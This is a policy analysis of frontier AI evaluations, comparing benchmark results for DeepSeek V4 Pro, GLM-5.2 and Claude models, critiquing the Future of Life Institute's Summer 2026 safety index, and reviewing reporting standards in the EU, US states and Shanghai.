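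| Benchmark (% score) | Availability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46 | 63 | not given |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 44 | 60 | 41 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | Public | 32 (estimated) | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74 | 79 | 73 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90 | 91 | 87 |
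| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 74 | 72 | 74 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 94 | 92 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97 | 92 | 90 |

V4 Pro is within five points of Opus 4.6 on the last six tests and 14 to 17 points behind on the first three. GPT-5.4 mini, which CAISI rates 250 points lower than Opus 4.6 overall, also comes within six points of it on the last six, so those tests are a poor guide to which of two strong models is better. On the mathematics tests, all three models are close to the maximum.

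Contamination, or memorised test answers, could explain part of the pattern, because it would raise V4 Pro's scores on public tests but not on PortBench. It explains the large gaps on the two non-public tests more easily than the one on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public test on which V4 Pro also did poorly. The difficulty of the tests could account for all three gaps.

DeepSeek chose the benchmarks for its report and could have left out unflattering ones. CAISI's estimate also depends on its choice of tests, because abstract reasoning, which has one test in the results table, counts as much as mathematics, which has three.

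CAISI's choice of tests also makes its reports harder to compare. The 15 benchmarks behind the overall rating in the GLM-5.2 report do not include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro was furthest behind Opus 4.6. The drop in the lag from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2 may therefore be due partly to the missing test and partly to progress in China.

### Z.ai's coding claim for GLM-5.2

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability "under similar token consumption". CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but it scored 41.7% on PortBench, well below the 60% that CAISI had measured for the older Opus 4.6 two months earlier.

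GLM-5.2 trailed on the public SWE-Bench Verified as well as the private PortBench. On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI measured it at 75%, Opus 4.6 at 79% and Opus 4.8 at 87%. Contamination could explain the shortfall on PortBench, but memorised answers cannot explain why GLM-5.2 did worse on a public test than Z.ai's claim would suggest.

PortBench is also a poor check on Z.ai's exact claim. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 both scored about 60% on it, so it cannot show whether another model belongs between them. GLM-5.2 also scored about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI measured as less capable overall. Rewriting a whole program may depend on skills that other coding tests barely measure.

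The token budget could also have affected the ranking, because a tight limit favours models that need few tokens over models that make good use of extra ones. CAISI allowed half as many tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified as on PortBench. It acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in budgets, prompts and agent software.

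The choice of prompt can change which model ranks higher. With Z.ai's recommended prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on the SMT 2025 mathematics test and Opus 4.8 scored 95.7%. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower, which would put it behind Opus 4.8. Testers may therefore underrate a model if they ignore its developer's advice on prompts. A developer's own comparison may favour its model if the prompt was tuned for that model and not for its rivals.

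Both statements about GLM-5.2 could therefore be true, because Z.ai was writing about "standard coding benchmarks" and CAISI about a private test that Z.ai could not have run. A customer whose work resembled the private test would learn more from it than from the standard benchmarks when choosing a model.

A developer's incentives depend on why it is measuring a dangerous ability. A company selling a coding model benefits from a high score and will look for the prompt and budget that produce it. In a safety test of hacking, a low score makes it easier to justify a release, so the company has less reason to try as hard to raise it. The same result can be used for either purpose. Z.ai's technical report for GLM-5 gave a score of 43.2% on the hacking benchmark CyberGym, and Meta used a nearly identical score for the first Muse Spark to help assess the risk. The two companies may have run the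 test differently, but Z.ai evidently had a measurement it could have used to start a risk assessment.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and six areas of safety, one of which is risk assessment. For that area, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on six points:

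- whether the company tests for dangerous abilities
- how thoroughly it tries to draw those abilities out, and how clearly it explains its methods
- whether it runs controlled trials of human uplift
- whether independent experts review its evaluations
- whether outsiders test the model before release
- whether it pays people who report safety flaws

Seven outside experts received the evidence and graded companies in the areas they knew. In the grading guide, an A means comprehensive evaluations with independent review, a D means fragmented assessments with weak methods, and an F means "no credible assessment". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the highest grade for risk assessment, a C+.

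| Company | Model considered | Outside testing before release | Risk assessment | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark (closed) | Eight organisations | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | None commissioned | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | No public mention | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | V4 | No public mention | F | F |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | No public mention | F | F |

Meta gave some of its outside testers a version of Muse Spark without refusal training. Z.ai confirmed in a survey that it had commissioned no outside tests of GLM-5 before release. The institute also recorded that Z.ai had released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations, but it found no details of those evaluations. A company can therefore get an F even if it did some testing, when it published nothing useful about that testing.

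Across all nine companies, the institute found no human uplift trial for the flagship models it considered and no independent review of the companies' own safety evaluations. Meta had run two uplift studies for Llama 3.1 in 2024, so it published less about uplift for a far more capable model.

The index is a weak guide to open-weight releases. Meta's and OpenAI's grades are both for closed models, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's case, and the evidence on dangerous-capability tests does not include OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. The institute did not grade Moonshot. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the release of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and both open Muse models.

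The evidence sheets also have flaws. The entry for Meta under manipulation is "Not Mentioned", although Meta had tested Muse Spark's ability to manipulate people in a simulation. The institute lists that test under other headings, so reviewers had the information but still criticised Meta in their summary for leaving manipulation out.

### Objections to the grades

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that prominent members of its panel share that concern. This could make the grades harsher. It is less likely to affect the evidence, since a sceptic can check whether DeepSeek published a biology test. The panel's judgement has more influence in turning that evidence into a letter grade. Reviewers could weight the six points as they liked, and the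 institute averaged their grades without publishing the individual ones, so readers cannot reconstruct Meta's D+.

The French developer Mistral, which came last overall, told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few powerful companies.

Mistral's objection is reasonable for one part of the index. The criteria for current harms include whether a company prevents fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards, which no developer can guarantee once the weights are public. The objection is much weaker for risk assessment, because developers of open-weight models can still measure a model's hacking ability, or invite outsiders to test it, before release. Independent scrutiny after release is valuable, but it comes too late to keep a dangerous model private.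 Casper and colleagues argue that developers need to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights.

A third difficulty is that the institute depends on what companies disclose. It acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice and must assume official reports are truthful. Meta and Z.ai answered its survey, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not.

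American companies commonly make voluntary public commitments, while Chinese companies are more likely to follow government rules and draft standards. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of those rules to make the comparison fairer. It found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses the most severe AI risks, so following the law alone would not have produced the missing tests.

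### What reporting standards ask for

No single standard covers all the assessments in the first table. The European Union's code of practice has the most detailed requirements among the rules that the Future of Life Institute summarises. It asks for three qualities in a model evaluation:

- **Internal validity:** the result reflects the model and not a mistake in the test. The Japanese institute's first run of GLM-5.3, in which the model never called the scoring tool in most tasks, would have failed on this point.
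- **External validity:** the result holds outside the test. Meta's six-hour planning exercise for Llama 3.1, for example, is limited evidence about months of laboratory work.
- **Reproducibility:** someone else can repeat the test and get a similar result. Meta's published hacking tests for Llama 3.1 come close. Its chemical and biological study does not, because Meta withheld the scores and the number of teams.

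Under the code, developers should also give qualified outside evaluators enough time, computing power and access, for example to a model's internal activations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can examine its activations, so publishing the weights provides part of this access. But publication does not give outsiders the version from before refusal training, and it comes too late for tests that might affect the release. Developers can do without outside evaluators if a comparable model has already proved safe, or if they cannot find any after a reasonable effort.

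State laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) require large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they deploy a model. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The institute's account of these provisions does not mention scores, sample sizes or test conditions. A developer could perhaps comply with a sentence like Meta's conclusion on hacking for Llama 4, which Meta published without supporting figures.

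A draft standard in Shanghai would require more detail in some respects. Evaluators would have to document their methods, analyse false positives and false negatives, and include quantitative data in the final report. The draft names biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as possible dangers, but it requires a specific evaluation only for help with cyberattacks. It is not in force, and it is unclear whether it would apply to developers outside Shanghai, such as Z.ai in Beijing or DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhejiang province.

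Better reporting would help researchers find out which safeguards work. When developers filter dangerous material from training data, they often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing power the filtering used, so Casper and colleagues could not properly compare their attempts. Without those figures, it is hard to tell why filtering worked well in UK AISI's joint research but achieved little in gpt-oss.

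Illinois will go further than the other two states by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. The auditor will see unredacted material, and the developer will have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit will check whether the developer followed the law and its own safety framework, so a company whose framework does not call for tests of fine-tuned versions could pass without running any.
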